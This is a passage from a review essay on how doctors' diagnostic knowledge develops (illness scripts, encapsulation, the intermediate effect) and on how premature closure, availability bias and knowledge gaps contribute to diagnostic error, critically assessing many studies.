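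As doctors see more patients, they reorganise this knowledge into illness scripts, which are stored outlines of diseases. The idea comes from a 1984 chapter by Feltovich and Barrows, who divided a script into three parts. The enabling conditions are features of the patient that make the disease more likely, such as age, occupation, travel or earlier illnesses. The fault is what goes wrong in the body. The consequences are the resulting complaints and findings. An experienced doctor's script contains much detail about enabling conditions and consequences but relatively little about the fault, which encapsulation has compressed.

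*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a young woman who comes in clutching the left side of her head and says the pain started slowly. The doctor thinks of migraine and expects the pain to be severe and throbbing and to get worse in bright light. If she confirms this, the doctor may assume, without asking, that sleep relieves the pain. If she has a fever, which doesn't fit the migraine script, the doctor has to consider another diagnosis, such as a brain abscess.

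Finally, doctors remember individual patients and use those memories to diagnose similar new patients. Schmidt and Boshuizen think that doctors keep the earlier kinds of knowledge and fall back on them when the newer kinds fail. Research by Patel and colleagues supports this. Specialists referred to disease mechanisms more when explaining cases outside their own field than cases within it. Specialists who did more research and saw fewer patients also referred to mechanisms more, even in their own field.

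A study of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) by Boshuizen and Schmidt tested whether doctors stop mentioning mechanisms because they have forgotten them. They gave 20 people at different levels the findings on 20 cards and asked them to think aloud while diagnosing the case, then to explain it in terms of mechanisms. The overlap between what people said while diagnosing and their later explanations was 56% for experts and 15% for novices, which fits the idea that the experts' clinical concepts contained the mechanisms. If experts had forgotten the mechanisms, they would have mentioned few of them in either task. If they remembered the mechanisms but no longer used them, their explanations would have had little to do with what they said while diagnosing.

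The evidence that scripts have a fixed order is weaker. Coughlin gave experts and novices a case in either normal or scrambled order. Scrambling badly disrupted the novices' recall, but the experts put the case back into the usual order when they recalled it. This might reflect how doctors store knowledge of diseases, or it might reflect the order in which they have presented patients to colleagues thousands of times.

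Hobus and colleagues studied how doctors use a patient's background, which is part of the enabling conditions. In 1987 they showed experienced and inexperienced family doctors 32 patients, each with a photograph, a chart and a main complaint, and asked for a first diagnostic hypothesis. The experienced doctors were right for almost 40% of the patients, compared with about 27% for the inexperienced doctors. The experienced doctors also remembered more of the background afterwards.

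A second experiment in 1988 removed the chart and photograph from some of the presentations. With everything available, the experienced doctors made twice as many correct diagnoses as the inexperienced ones. With only the complaint, the experienced doctors' correct diagnoses fell by about half, while the inexperienced doctors' hardly changed. By those figures, nearly all the advantage of experience came from using the patient's background. A vignette that gives only the complaint may therefore hide most of what experience adds.

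However, these experiments do not show that doctors store the background as a script. A doctor who simply knew how common each disease is among people of a given age and history would show the same pattern. Hobus and colleagues provide good evidence that experienced doctors know and use this information, but weaker evidence about how they arrange it in memory.

### Why students can remember more of a case than doctors

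Several researchers have found that recall of a medical case rises during medical school and then falls among experienced doctors. They call this the intermediate effect, because people in the middle of their training remember the most. In most other fields, people who know more about a subject remember more of what they read or see. Chess masters remember the positions of pieces better than ordinary players, and people who know a lot about baseball remember more of a report of a game.

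Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, used a case of the heart infection described above to try to explain it. The 120 participants were 24 first-year health sciences students, who served as laypeople; 24 medical students from each of the second, fourth and sixth years; and 24 internists with at least two years' experience. They had three and a half minutes, one and a quarter minutes or 30 seconds to read the case, which contained 71 separate statements in 270 words. Then they wrote down what they remembered, gave a diagnosis and explained what was going wrong in the patient's body.

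With the longest reading time, the medical students in all three years recalled more than the internists, who recalled less than the laypeople. Yet diagnostic accuracy rose steadily with training and was highest among the internists. With only 30 seconds, the students' recall dropped sharply and the intermediate effect, in which students recall more than experts, disappeared. The internists' recall did not differ significantly between the three reading times.

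The internists also condensed the case, writing about five times as many summarising statements as the sixth-year students. A phrase such as "septic condition" covers 26 of the case's 71 statements, so a doctor who writes it scores few points for recall but has understood a large part of the case. One fourth-year student used 42 statements to explain the illness and tried to account for nearly every finding. An internist with 11 years' experience used 10 and did not mention bacteria.

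To test how much the detailed knowledge mattered, Schmidt and Boshuizen asked another 100 people to say everything they knew about the infection, for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes, before reading the case for 30 seconds. The internists said the most, so a lack of knowledge or effort evidently wasn't why internists wrote so little. Speaking for longer improved the medical students' recall of the case but made no difference to the internists'. This is good evidence that students use detailed causal knowledge to make sense of a case and that internists rely on it much less. Schmidt and Boshuizen also take seriously the possibility that doctors write briefly because they report on patients every day and have learned a professional shorthand, which is harder to rule out.

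The intermediate effect has not been reproduced consistently. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1998) repeated most of the earlier study's design with four cases from internal medicine. Recall rose with expertise, and shorter reading times reduced it equally at every level. The results differed because the internists remembered much more than those in the earlier study, and the researchers could not explain why. The older evidence is also less consistent than it looks. Schmidt and Boshuizen cite *Recall of medical information by students and doctors* (Claessen and Boshuizen, 1985) as showing that residents recalled more than family doctors and junior students, but its summary reports no significant difference between groups in the amount recalled. However, Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) found the effect in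 dentistry, where fifth-year students wrote down more than both experts and students in earlier years.

van de Wiel and colleagues conclude that experts can represent a case in either condensed or detailed form. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory's predictions, since both high and low recall by experts would now fit. To make it testable, someone has to say in advance when experts will use each form. Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case*, suggest one condition. Instructions that prompted a more detailed analysis affected only the experts' recall, and they propose that experts remember more than others only when something disrupts their normal way of processing a case.

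The evidence for encapsulation is stronger than the evidence for the intermediate effect. In *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000) found that the proportion of encapsulating concepts in people's recall and explanations increased with expertise, even when doctors worked outside their own specialty. But how much someone remembers from a case is a poor measure of how well they diagnose.

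Growth isn't steady at the start of training either. *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum* reports that first-year medical students expressed fewer statements and concepts than premedical students, third-years or residents. It attributes this dip to anxiety and embarrassment, which made it hard for the first-years to use what they knew.

Most of these studies compare students with experienced doctors and leave out junior doctors. Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Expertise in clinical pathology*, included them. They asked 13 pathologists, 12 residents and 13 second-year medical students to diagnose seven slides of bowel tissue with a digital microscope and then explain their answers. The pathologists spent 47% of their time at low magnification, compared with 34% for the residents, and often compared what they saw with normal tissue. The residents more often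 named specific abnormalities, while the students talked about colours and shapes. The residents also zoomed in and out more than the pathologists, apparently to check what they had noticed. It looks as if residents already had the right concepts but still needed to inspect the details. The explanations are weaker evidence than the microscope data, because residents and students forgot to give them more often than pathologists did.

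### Remembered patients and typical patients

Norman and Brooks disagree with the emphasis on scripts. They think experts diagnose well largely because they have seen many patients and can recall one who resembles the patient in front of them.

Allen joined them in an experiment with first-year medical students. The students learned rules for diagnosing skin diseases and practised on 24 slides showing six diseases. Later they diagnosed ambiguous new slides with the rules still in front of them. For each ambiguous slide, some students had practised on a similar-looking example of the same disease, and others on a similar-looking example of a different one. For instance, before seeing lichen planus (an inflammatory skin disease) on a wrist, a student might have practised on another wrist with lichen planus or on a wrist with contact dermatitis (a skin reaction to something the person has touched).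 The rules did not mention the location of the rash. Students who had practised on an example of the same disease were correct 94% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had practised on an example of a different disease. The examples still influenced diagnoses a week later.

The gap is large, and it arose even though the students could look up the rules. But as described, the study compared only helpful and misleading examples, so it cannot show how much the helpful ones helped and how much the misleading ones harmed. The participants were also beginners, whereas the claim is about experts. Schmidt and Mamede cite later work by Brooks, Norman and Allen in which a similar earlier case improved diagnosis of a skin disease. They also cite a study by Hatala and colleagues in which a similarity with no diagnostic value, such as a shared occupation, affected the diagnosis.

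Bordage and Zacks proposed that doctors store a prototype of each disease, its most typical form, and compare new patients with it. This fits the finding that the students in Minnesota thought mainly of the classic version of each heart defect. It would also explain why textbook cases are easier to diagnose than unusual ones.

Suppose a schoolteacher has an itchy rash that could be lichen planus or contact dermatitis. A doctor who uses prototypes should judge only how closely the rash resembles the typical form of each disease. A doctor who uses scripts should also lean towards contact dermatitis on hearing that the teacher has just started working with cement at weekends, because cement irritates the skin. A doctor who uses remembered patients might lean the same way just because last week's patient with contact dermatitis was also a schoolteacher, even though teaching has nothing to do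 with the rash.

The findings on irrelevant similarities therefore support the view that memories of individual patients are at least part of the explanation. The effect of relevant background in the experiments by Hobus and colleagues fits scripts better than bare prototypes, but it also fits memories of individual patients, since doctors remember who their patients were. Such memories could also explain why typical cases are easier. Most of the patients a doctor has seen with a disease were fairly typical, so a typical new patient will resemble more of them. A doctor who stored only individual patients could therefore behave much like one who stored an average.

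Researchers have also tried to separate the views by asking whether beginners or experts rely more on remembered patients. The two camps are closer on this question than *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* (Devantier, Minda and colleagues, 2009) suggests. According to that paper, Norman and Brooks expect experts to rely on them more, because beginners have too few patients to remember, while Schmidt and Boshuizen expect beginners to be swayed by a recent or unusual patient and experts to use general scripts. But in their own 1993 account of the stages, Schmidt and Boshuizen put remembered patients last, as something doctors acquire through practice.

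Devantier and colleagues' own experiment tested the question only indirectly. Participants chose which of two patients best matched a third. One option resembled the third patient superficially, such as in age. The other shared a deeper feature, such as a problem with self-injecting insulin, even if arthritis caused it in one patient and blindness in the other. Students chose the deeper match less often than endocrinologists did, while residents did not differ from the endocrinologists. This suggests that people learn fairly early in practice to group patients by what matters medically, but with only eight residents and 11 endocrinologists, the study could easily have missed a difference between those two groups.

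Schmidt and Mamede think that several of these forms of knowledge probably coexist, and that doctors draw on whichever they need. For example, a doctor could have a general script for contact dermatitis, a sharper picture of its usual appearance, and a vivid memory of the schoolteacher they saw last week. But a theory that includes all three can explain almost any result after the fact, so it is useful only if it specifies which form a doctor will use for which patient. It might predict, for instance, that remembered patients matter most when the findings are ambiguous and the doctor has recently seen a very similar patient. Researchers could test this by varying the ambiguity of the findings and the time since the similar patient within the same group of doctors.

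### Measuring illness scripts directly

Teachers would like to see how well a student's illness scripts are developing before the student misses a diagnosis. In *‘Tell me what you know’*, Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried a simple way to do this. They gave students from all six years at seven Brazilian medical schools five minutes to type everything they knew about a heart attack, then another five for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The researchers divided 447 answers on heart attacks and 429 on COPD into small units of meaning, counted the correct units, and recorded which of eight topics these covered, such as causes, examination findings and treatment.

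The typical number of correct ideas about COPD rose from 3 in the first year to 10 in the third and 14 in the fifth. For heart attacks it rose from 8 to 14 and then 18. Most of the growth came by the third year, when students at these schools start seeing more patients. The counts correlated moderately with scores on a general knowledge test (0.56 for COPD and 0.46 for heart attacks), so they partly reflect what students know.

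The results for organisation are less convincing. Valente and colleagues measured how far students kept ideas on the same topic together, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect grouping. They multiplied this score by the base-10 logarithm of the number of topics covered, to give credit for breadth. For COPD, the adjusted score rose from 0.31 in the first year to 0.60 in the sixth, but the unadjusted score barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.80. The typical number of topics rose from two to five (logarithms 0.30 and 0.70), so the apparent improvement in organisation for COPD is almost entirely an increase in breadth. For heart attacks, the grouping score also improved, from 0.59 to 1.00.

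The method did not capture encapsulation. Students in every year used very few summarising concepts, and the two scorers often disagreed about which ideas qualified. The instructions may have caused this, because students who have to write everything they know about a disease have good reason to explain a concept like "atherosclerosis" (the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries) rather than just name it. Asking students to explain a patient's case might work better, since it would give them something to summarise.

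The levelling off after the third year is also hard to interpret. From that year on, students typically used nearly all of the five minutes, so the more advanced ones may have known more than they had time to show. Only about one in eight of the invited students took part, straight after a four-hour exam. Valente and colleagues did not test any qualified doctors, but they want to include practising doctors next. That would help to show whether scores keep rising after graduation and whether a high score is related to diagnosing patients correctly.

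## Premature closure and how it is measured

An experienced doctor can recognise a disease from a few findings, but is sometimes wrong and never goes back to check. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis early and then giving too little consideration to alternatives. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines it in nearly the same way, but specifies that the neglected alternatives must be reasonable. Deciding quickly is not premature closure if the doctor keeps testing the decision, and neither is dropping an alternative because the findings rule it out.

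Some definitions are stricter. The *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, defines premature closure as accepting any diagnosis "before it has been fully verified". Doctors rarely verify a cold or a sprained ankle fully, so this definition, taken literally, would classify much of ordinary practice as error.

### Similar errors

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses a case that helps to separate premature closure from similar errors. A 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has checked recently whether it has come back. He also drinks a lot and has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, a liver with an irregular surface, and shrunken testicles. The correct diagnosis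 is cirrhosis. The old cancer is a salient distracting finding, a striking detail that points to a wrong diagnosis.

| Term | What the lawyer's doctor might do |
|---|---|
| Premature closure | Decide that the cancer has returned and stop considering other diseases |
| Anchoring | Keep liver disease in mind, but give the old cancer too much weight as signs of liver disease accumulate |
| Confirmation bias | Order tests that could show the cancer has spread, and ask nothing about alcohol |
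| Search satisficing | Correctly diagnose cirrhosis, but not check for a liver tumour as well |
| Justified early stopping | Diagnose cirrhosis after the physical examination because nothing else fits nearly as well |

One error can lead to another, and an observer often can't tell which has occurred. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors treated a simulated patient. Of those who started without a misleading diagnosis, 20 out of 21 got the case right. Of those who started with a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), 15 out of 23 got it right, and six kept the wrong diagnosis. The trial is good evidence that starting with a wrong diagnosis causes errors, but the six who kept it might have anchored on it, looked only for evidence that supported it, or stopped looking.

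Search satisficing is different because the first diagnosis may be right. Redelmeier and Shafir (2023), in *The fallacy of a single diagnosis*, described patients with symptoms of COVID-19 to health workers and members of the public. Participants tended to overlook the chance of COVID-19 when the patient also had another diagnosis, such as flu. Judging COVID-19 somewhat less likely is reasonable, since flu already accounts for the symptoms, but a patient can have both.

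### Stopping early and being right

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients like the lawyer, diagnoses cirrhosis in each as soon as the physical examination is over, and is right 95 times. If the hospital reviews only the five mistakes, it will find that the doctor settled on a diagnosis early and neglected the alternatives each time, but the doctor also did this in the 95 correct cases. Whether the doctor has a problem with premature closure or a sensible stopping rule depends on how dangerous the missed diseases are and how much trouble it would be to check for them.

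A doctor can also close prematurely and still be right. If the findings supported cancer and cirrhosis equally well, and the doctor correctly chose cirrhosis without checking further, that would be luck. A reviewer has to judge whether the doctor stopped too soon by what the evidence justified at that moment.

This is hard to do once the reviewer knows the answer. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as predictable after learning what it was. A reviewer who knows that the lawyer had cirrhosis will probably think that the drinking and the blood vessels on his chest made it obvious. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, warns of this bias in studies of diagnostic error, and of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result. Reviewers could avoid both by judging the doctor's reasoning without knowing the final diagnosis, but they might still disagree.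 In *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) points out that attempts have failed to show that reviewers agree on which biases are present in a case.

### Reviewed errors, problem lists and simulated emergencies

Graber and colleagues collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and listed every contributing factor. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and later work often starts from this result.

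However, the study included only diagnostic errors, so it can't show how often doctors stop just as early but are right, or how much stopping early raises the risk of a mistake. Premature closure also rarely acted alone, since Graber and colleagues found an average of 5.9 contributing factors in each of the 93 cases that involved more than bad luck. Medical records also often leave out the diseases a doctor considered and dismissed.

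In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) asked physicians, residents and medical students to write complete, precise problem lists from three case summaries, so they did not need to collect cases that had gone wrong. A problem list includes everything about a patient that needs explanation or treatment. Someone who writes "recurrent prostate cancer" for the lawyer but omits his liver problem has presumably stopped thinking about it. The raters found premature closure often and largely agreed on where it occurred.

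Agreement between raters shows that they applied the same rule, but a short list may not be a sign of premature closure. In the recall experiments by Schmidt and Boshuizen, internists condensed many findings into a phrase such as "septic condition" and still diagnosed the case better than students did. A rater could easily mistake such a summary for premature closure.

In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) studied 25 junior doctors (interns) at an Australian hospital in 70 simulated emergencies during 2014. The patient was a computerised mannequin, and actors played the interns' colleagues. The patient and the nurse asked the interns what they were thinking, and two critical-care specialists later rated the videos. The raters judged that premature closure occurred in 78.6% of the sessions (55 of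 70), yet the interns reached the correct diagnosis in 57. At least 42 of the 55 sessions with premature closure must therefore have ended in the correct diagnosis, even if all 15 of the others did too.

Either premature closure is usually harmless, or the raters often counted reasonable early stopping as premature. The questionnaire suggests that the second is at least partly true. One of its two items on premature closure was whether the intern had failed to consider a thorough differential. But one of the emergencies was a diabetic patient with dangerously low blood sugar, and an intern who measures the sugar and treats it has little reason to list other causes first. The other item was a tendency to "anchor" on a striking feature early on. Prakash and colleagues report that anchoring and premature closure often occurred together, but some of that association would arise because the premature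 closure score includes a question about anchoring.

### Measuring reading time

A more direct approach is to time people as they work through a case. Al Essa and colleagues reasoned that a student who has settled on a diagnosis should spend less time on the information that follows. If a distracting finding leaves the student weighing two diagnoses, the student should take longer.

Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each read 12 vignettes, four without a distracting finding, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the computer recorded how long each student spent on each screen.

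| Average result | No distracting finding | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that matched the distracting finding (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time, whole case (seconds per word) | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |
| Reading time, physical examination (seconds per word) | 0.486 | 0.410 | 0.466 |

When the distracting finding came first, students read about 11% faster than when there was none, and their accuracy fell by more than half. When it came last, accuracy also fell, but reading time did not change significantly. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two positions (0.11 against 0.17).

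Reading time per word over the whole case is a weak measure of skimming, because the distracting finding adds words, and if those words are easy to read, they lower the average even if nobody skims. Reading time for the physical examination is a better measure, because its text was presumably the same whether or not a distracting finding appeared earlier. Students read it about 16% faster when one did, so they probably paid less attention to later information.

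Faster reading does not explain most of the errors, though. The distracting finding misled students almost as often when it came at the end of the case, where they had little left to skim. Al Essa and colleagues also compared average times between conditions and did not report whether students read faster in the cases they got wrong.

The researchers concede that the shorter times could reflect confirmation bias, since a student might skim the rest of a case for anything that supports the first idea. They may also have made the effect larger by telling students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and by adding that "the first impression is often correct". Every student received these instructions for every case, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference between conditions, but students with more time might have skimmed less.

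Norman's more basic objection is that the students did not know the detail was a distraction. A man who has had prostate cancer is more likely to have cancer now than a man who hasn't, so a rational reader would also move towards that diagnosis. Norman used an AI system to model the probabilities for the lawyer's case and reports that the results confirmed this. The objection is a good reason not to call every wrong answer in the experiment biased, but it explains less about the order effect because, as Norman accepts, the same facts should lead to the same probabilities wherever they appear.

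The reading times are harder to judge. Skimming the rest of a case after a striking detail looks careless when researchers wrote the vignette to mislead, but it might be a reasonable way to save time in a clinic where such details usually point to the right disease.

Al Essa and colleagues believe they are the first to measure premature closure directly, but an earlier study had recorded how doctors gathered information. *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* describes 84 family physicians who worked on a case that could be either a heart problem or a musculoskeletal one. Forty-seven gave only the musculoskeletal diagnosis, and 45 of those sent the patient home with painkillers. They had obtained less information and spent less time than the doctors who diagnosed a heart problem. Stopping early was hard to justify here, even if a muscle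 strain was more likely, because a heart problem could kill the patient. However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to stop early, and some may have asked less because they didn't know what to ask.

### Whether seniority changes the rate

There is very little direct evidence on whether senior doctors close prematurely more or less often than junior doctors. Graber and colleagues studied internists, Prakash and colleagues studied interns, and Al Essa and colleagues studied students, so none compared junior with senior doctors. The few researchers who made this comparison used different measures.

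Voytovich and colleagues made the most direct comparison and found premature closure about equally often at every level of training. But they used only three cases, and if raters sometimes mistake condensed lists for premature closure, the true rate among experienced doctors could be lower than they reported.

Prakash and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to support their conclusion that premature closure did not change over the interns' year. The odds ratio for more time in the job was 0.75, where below 1 means less premature closure. The confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 1.08, which is compatible with a substantial improvement or with none.

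Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, conclude that premature closure increases with expertise. They attributed 10% of 304 wrong diagnoses by students in Munich to premature closure, which was much more prominent in the errors that Graber and colleagues reviewed. But Braun and colleagues assigned one cause to each error, whereas Graber and colleagues listed nearly six per error. Premature closure can also account for a larger share of senior doctors' errors simply because they make fewer errors of other kinds.

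*Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* (Crowley, Legowski and colleagues, 2012) found the clearest increase with seniority. The researchers asked 71 pathologists to diagnose slides of skin disease and used software to detect search satisficing, which they treat as a route to premature closure. The software counted a case if the participant entered a hypothesis, accepted it without recording any more findings, and gave a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. The median rate was 13.8% of cases for first- and second-year residents, 26.7% for third- and fourth-year residents, and 30.0% for the most senior group.

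This rule does not count people who did the same thing and were right. Participants also did not have to record every finding they noticed, so someone who looked carefully but recorded little could meet the definition. The "senior" group consisted of fellows and attendings in their first two years, so the study does not show how doctors with decades of practice behave. Crowley and colleagues also cite a study by Heller and colleagues that found the opposite among residents, with first-years satisficing more than their seniors on written cases.

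*Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* (Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues, 2017) tested 25 students, 25 residents and 25 faculty members on four vignettes. The first four rounds of information pointed towards a narrowing range of diseases, and later rounds contradicted the earlier ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants did better if they asked for more information, considered more diseases and changed their minds when the evidence changed. Faculty members' greater knowledge evidently gave them no large advantage, perhaps because Krupat and colleagues had designed the cases so that the early pattern would mislead.

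Reluctance to change a diagnosis isn't a reliable sign of premature closure either. In *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) showed 256 practising physicians a patient with possible heart disease and asked for a diagnosis halfway through the case and again at the end. The less experienced physicians changed their diagnosis more often. According to Lin, who summarised the study for an emergency-medicine website, both groups switched from another diagnosis to heart disease about equally often, so the extra changes were mostly not corrections.

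### Giving doctors a second chance

*Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine nephrologists (kidney specialists) with more than ten years' experience and six nephrology residents could recover from a poor first diagnosis. For each of ten cases, the doctors read the main complaint and some background, then gave a first diagnosis. They then received the rest of the case, with instructions either to list the possible diseases and weigh the findings for and against each, or to draw a diagram for working out the cause of the complaint.

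The nephrologists improved from 31.1% correct to 65.6%, and the residents from 40.0% to 70.0%. Bass and colleagues attribute the improvement to the analysis. But the participants also had much more information the second time, and no group received that information without instructions to analyse it. Bass and colleagues correctly argue that more thinking does not always help, but this does not rule out the simpler explanation that the extra information led to the improvement. The first diagnoses were also not necessarily examples of premature closure, because the researchers required an answer before providing most of the evidence.

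The nephrologists' behaviour makes that explanation more plausible. They didn't produce a diagram or set of rules in 70% of the cases where they were supposed to, yet their accuracy in the diagram condition was not significantly different from their accuracy when they weighed each disease. They may have analysed the cases in their own way, but they didn't seem to need the prescribed method. Among the residents, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 5.69 times as high with a diagram (confidence interval 1.59 to 20.33). The residents received the full case either way, so extra data can't explain the difference, but there were only six of them.

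The errors that remained at the end are more relevant to premature closure, because Bass and colleagues considered the full information sufficient for a correct diagnosis. The nephrologists still got 31 of 90 final answers wrong (34%) and the residents 18 of 60 (30%). With so few doctors, this is no evidence of a difference between the groups. We also can't tell from the final answers which doctors had stopped considering alternatives and which had considered the right disease and rejected it.

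## Biased reasoning or missing knowledge as the cause of errors

A doctor who sticks with a wrong diagnosis may have stopped thinking too soon, or may not know enough to see what is wrong with it. Researchers disagree about which happens more often. Doctors need to learn better habits if the problem is mostly careless thinking, or more about the diseases they confuse if it is mostly missing knowledge.

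*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a 55-year-old man who went to a walk-in clinic just before closing on a busy day. He had been constipated for four days, his lower back hurt and his legs tingled. The doctor prescribed a stronger laxative. That night the man could not urinate, and an emergency doctor found cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. Croskerry and colleagues blame several biases, including premature closure, and suggest that the clinic doctor was tired. But the doctor may not have known that a spinal problem can cause both constipation and tingling legs. Croskerry and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from the case how the doctor was thinking.

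### Two accounts of the same mistake

Both sides use dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 thinking is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, as when a doctor recognises shingles at a glance. Type 2 thinking is slow and deliberate, as when a doctor lists the possible causes of a low sodium level and checks each against the blood results. Many researchers call them System 1 and System 2. People switch between them, and a task that first needs Type 2 thinking can become automatic with practice.

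In *Clinical cognition and diagnostic error* (2009), Croskerry argued that this theory explains how diagnosis fails. The 2013 paper sets out the argument in more detail:

1. Doctors make most of their decisions with Type 1 thinking.
2. Type 1 thinking relies on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail in predictable ways. These predictable failures are biases.
3. Doctors rarely correct the resulting mistakes, because they are not aware of the thinking that led to them.
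4. Type 2 thinking can override a wrong intuition, if something prompts the doctor to use it.

It follows that doctors should learn to recognise situations where biases arise, and slow down in them. Croskerry and colleagues call this debiasing. They don't claim that intuition is always worse than deliberate thinking, which they accept can also be biased. They wrote that evidence for the role of bias in medical errors was still scarce, and they relied partly on research from other fields.

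Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, reject most of this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fast and slow thinking differ mainly in the knowledge they draw on. Fast thinking uses memories of earlier patients, and slow thinking uses formal knowledge.
2. Doctors make mistakes with both.
3. They make them because they can't bring the right knowledge to mind, whichever type of thinking they use.

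On this view, a doctor who doesn't know which findings separate two diseases will confuse them even when reasoning slowly, so teachers should concentrate on those findings.

The bias account has been more popular. Norman and Eva (2010), in *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning*, described it as the consensus of the literature on diagnostic error. A 2026 teaching guide, *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, still attributes errors largely to biases rather than gaps in medical knowledge. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, count Redelmeier as well as Croskerry among its supporters. Mamede has worked on both sides, co-authoring the 2013 paper and later leading several experiments on the role of knowledge.

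Reviews of past errors can't settle the dispute. Graber, Franklin and Gordon blamed a lack of knowledge for only about 3% of the 100 errors they collected. In one case, a doctor diagnosed sepsis because a patient had a high white-cell count, although the count was stable and came from a bone-marrow disease. They classified this as giving a finding too much weight, but Mamede and colleagues point out that the doctor may have known about the disease without knowing that it could produce such a count. Reviewers also tend to find what they are asked to look for. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents used a list of biases to review their own cases and named an average of 3.7 biases per case, but 11 of them also said that a gap in their knowledge had contributed.

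The two accounts are hardest to separate when a doctor knows about a disease but doesn't think of it. Six of the participants in the Minnesota heart study didn't mention a narrowing below the aortic valve, but described it well when asked. Croskerry could call this a bias towards the more common disease, while Norman and colleagues could call it a lack of access to knowledge. If "knowledge" includes whatever a doctor fails to recall at the right moment, almost any error is a knowledge error, and attributing errors to missing knowledge explains very little. A narrower claim, that doctors who know the findings that separate two diseases will confuse them less often, is easier to test.

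### Experiments that try to mislead doctors

Most of the experiments concern availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because a similar case comes easily to mind. The best-known, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010), tested 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first read six cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and judged whether the diagnosis was right. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled cases they had just read but had different diagnoses. Finally, they went back to these four and reflected on them in a set way, listing the findings for and against their first answer, the findings they would have expected but didn't see, and the alternative diagnoses.

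| Average score (out of 4) | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Other cases, quick diagnosis | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Look-alike cases, quick diagnosis | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| Look-alike cases, after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-years did worse on the look-alike cases, and they gave the earlier diagnosis 1.44 times per resident, against 0.72 when they had not just read a similar case. Availability bias would produce both results. The first-years did better on the look-alike cases, which is harder to explain, since immunity to the bias alone should have left their two scores about equal. Reading a similar case may have reminded them of a group of diseases they would otherwise have forgotten, or the difference may be chance, since there were only 18 first-years. Averaged over both years, the residents scored 1.79 on the look-alike cases and 1.81 on the others, so the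 earlier cases did no harm overall.

Reflection recovered about three quarters of what the second-years had lost. However, the first-years, who had shown no bias, also improved. Some of the improvement probably came from a second, slower look at a case, and no group took a second look without the reflection instructions. The residents also didn't reflect on the other four cases, so we can't tell whether reflection helps more when a doctor has been misled.

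Just reading about a disease can mislead doctors when they later diagnose cases that resemble it. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014), 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, their average accuracy was 0.56 on cases that looked like the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that looked like the other one.

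One recent case can evidently mislead some residents on some cases, but researchers can't produce the bias reliably. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) used the Rotterdam method with new cases and 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States, more than three times as many as in the 2010 study. The residents did not give the earlier diagnosis significantly more often after reading a similar case.

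We also learn little from any of these experiments about how much availability harms diagnosis in practice. The researchers chose look-alike cases for which the earlier diagnosis was always wrong, so having it in mind could hardly help. On a real ward, the disease a doctor saw yesterday may be going round, so remembering it could help. In the skin-disease experiments by Norman, Brooks and Allen, a similar earlier case helped when it had the same diagnosis.

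### Knowing what separates look-alike diseases

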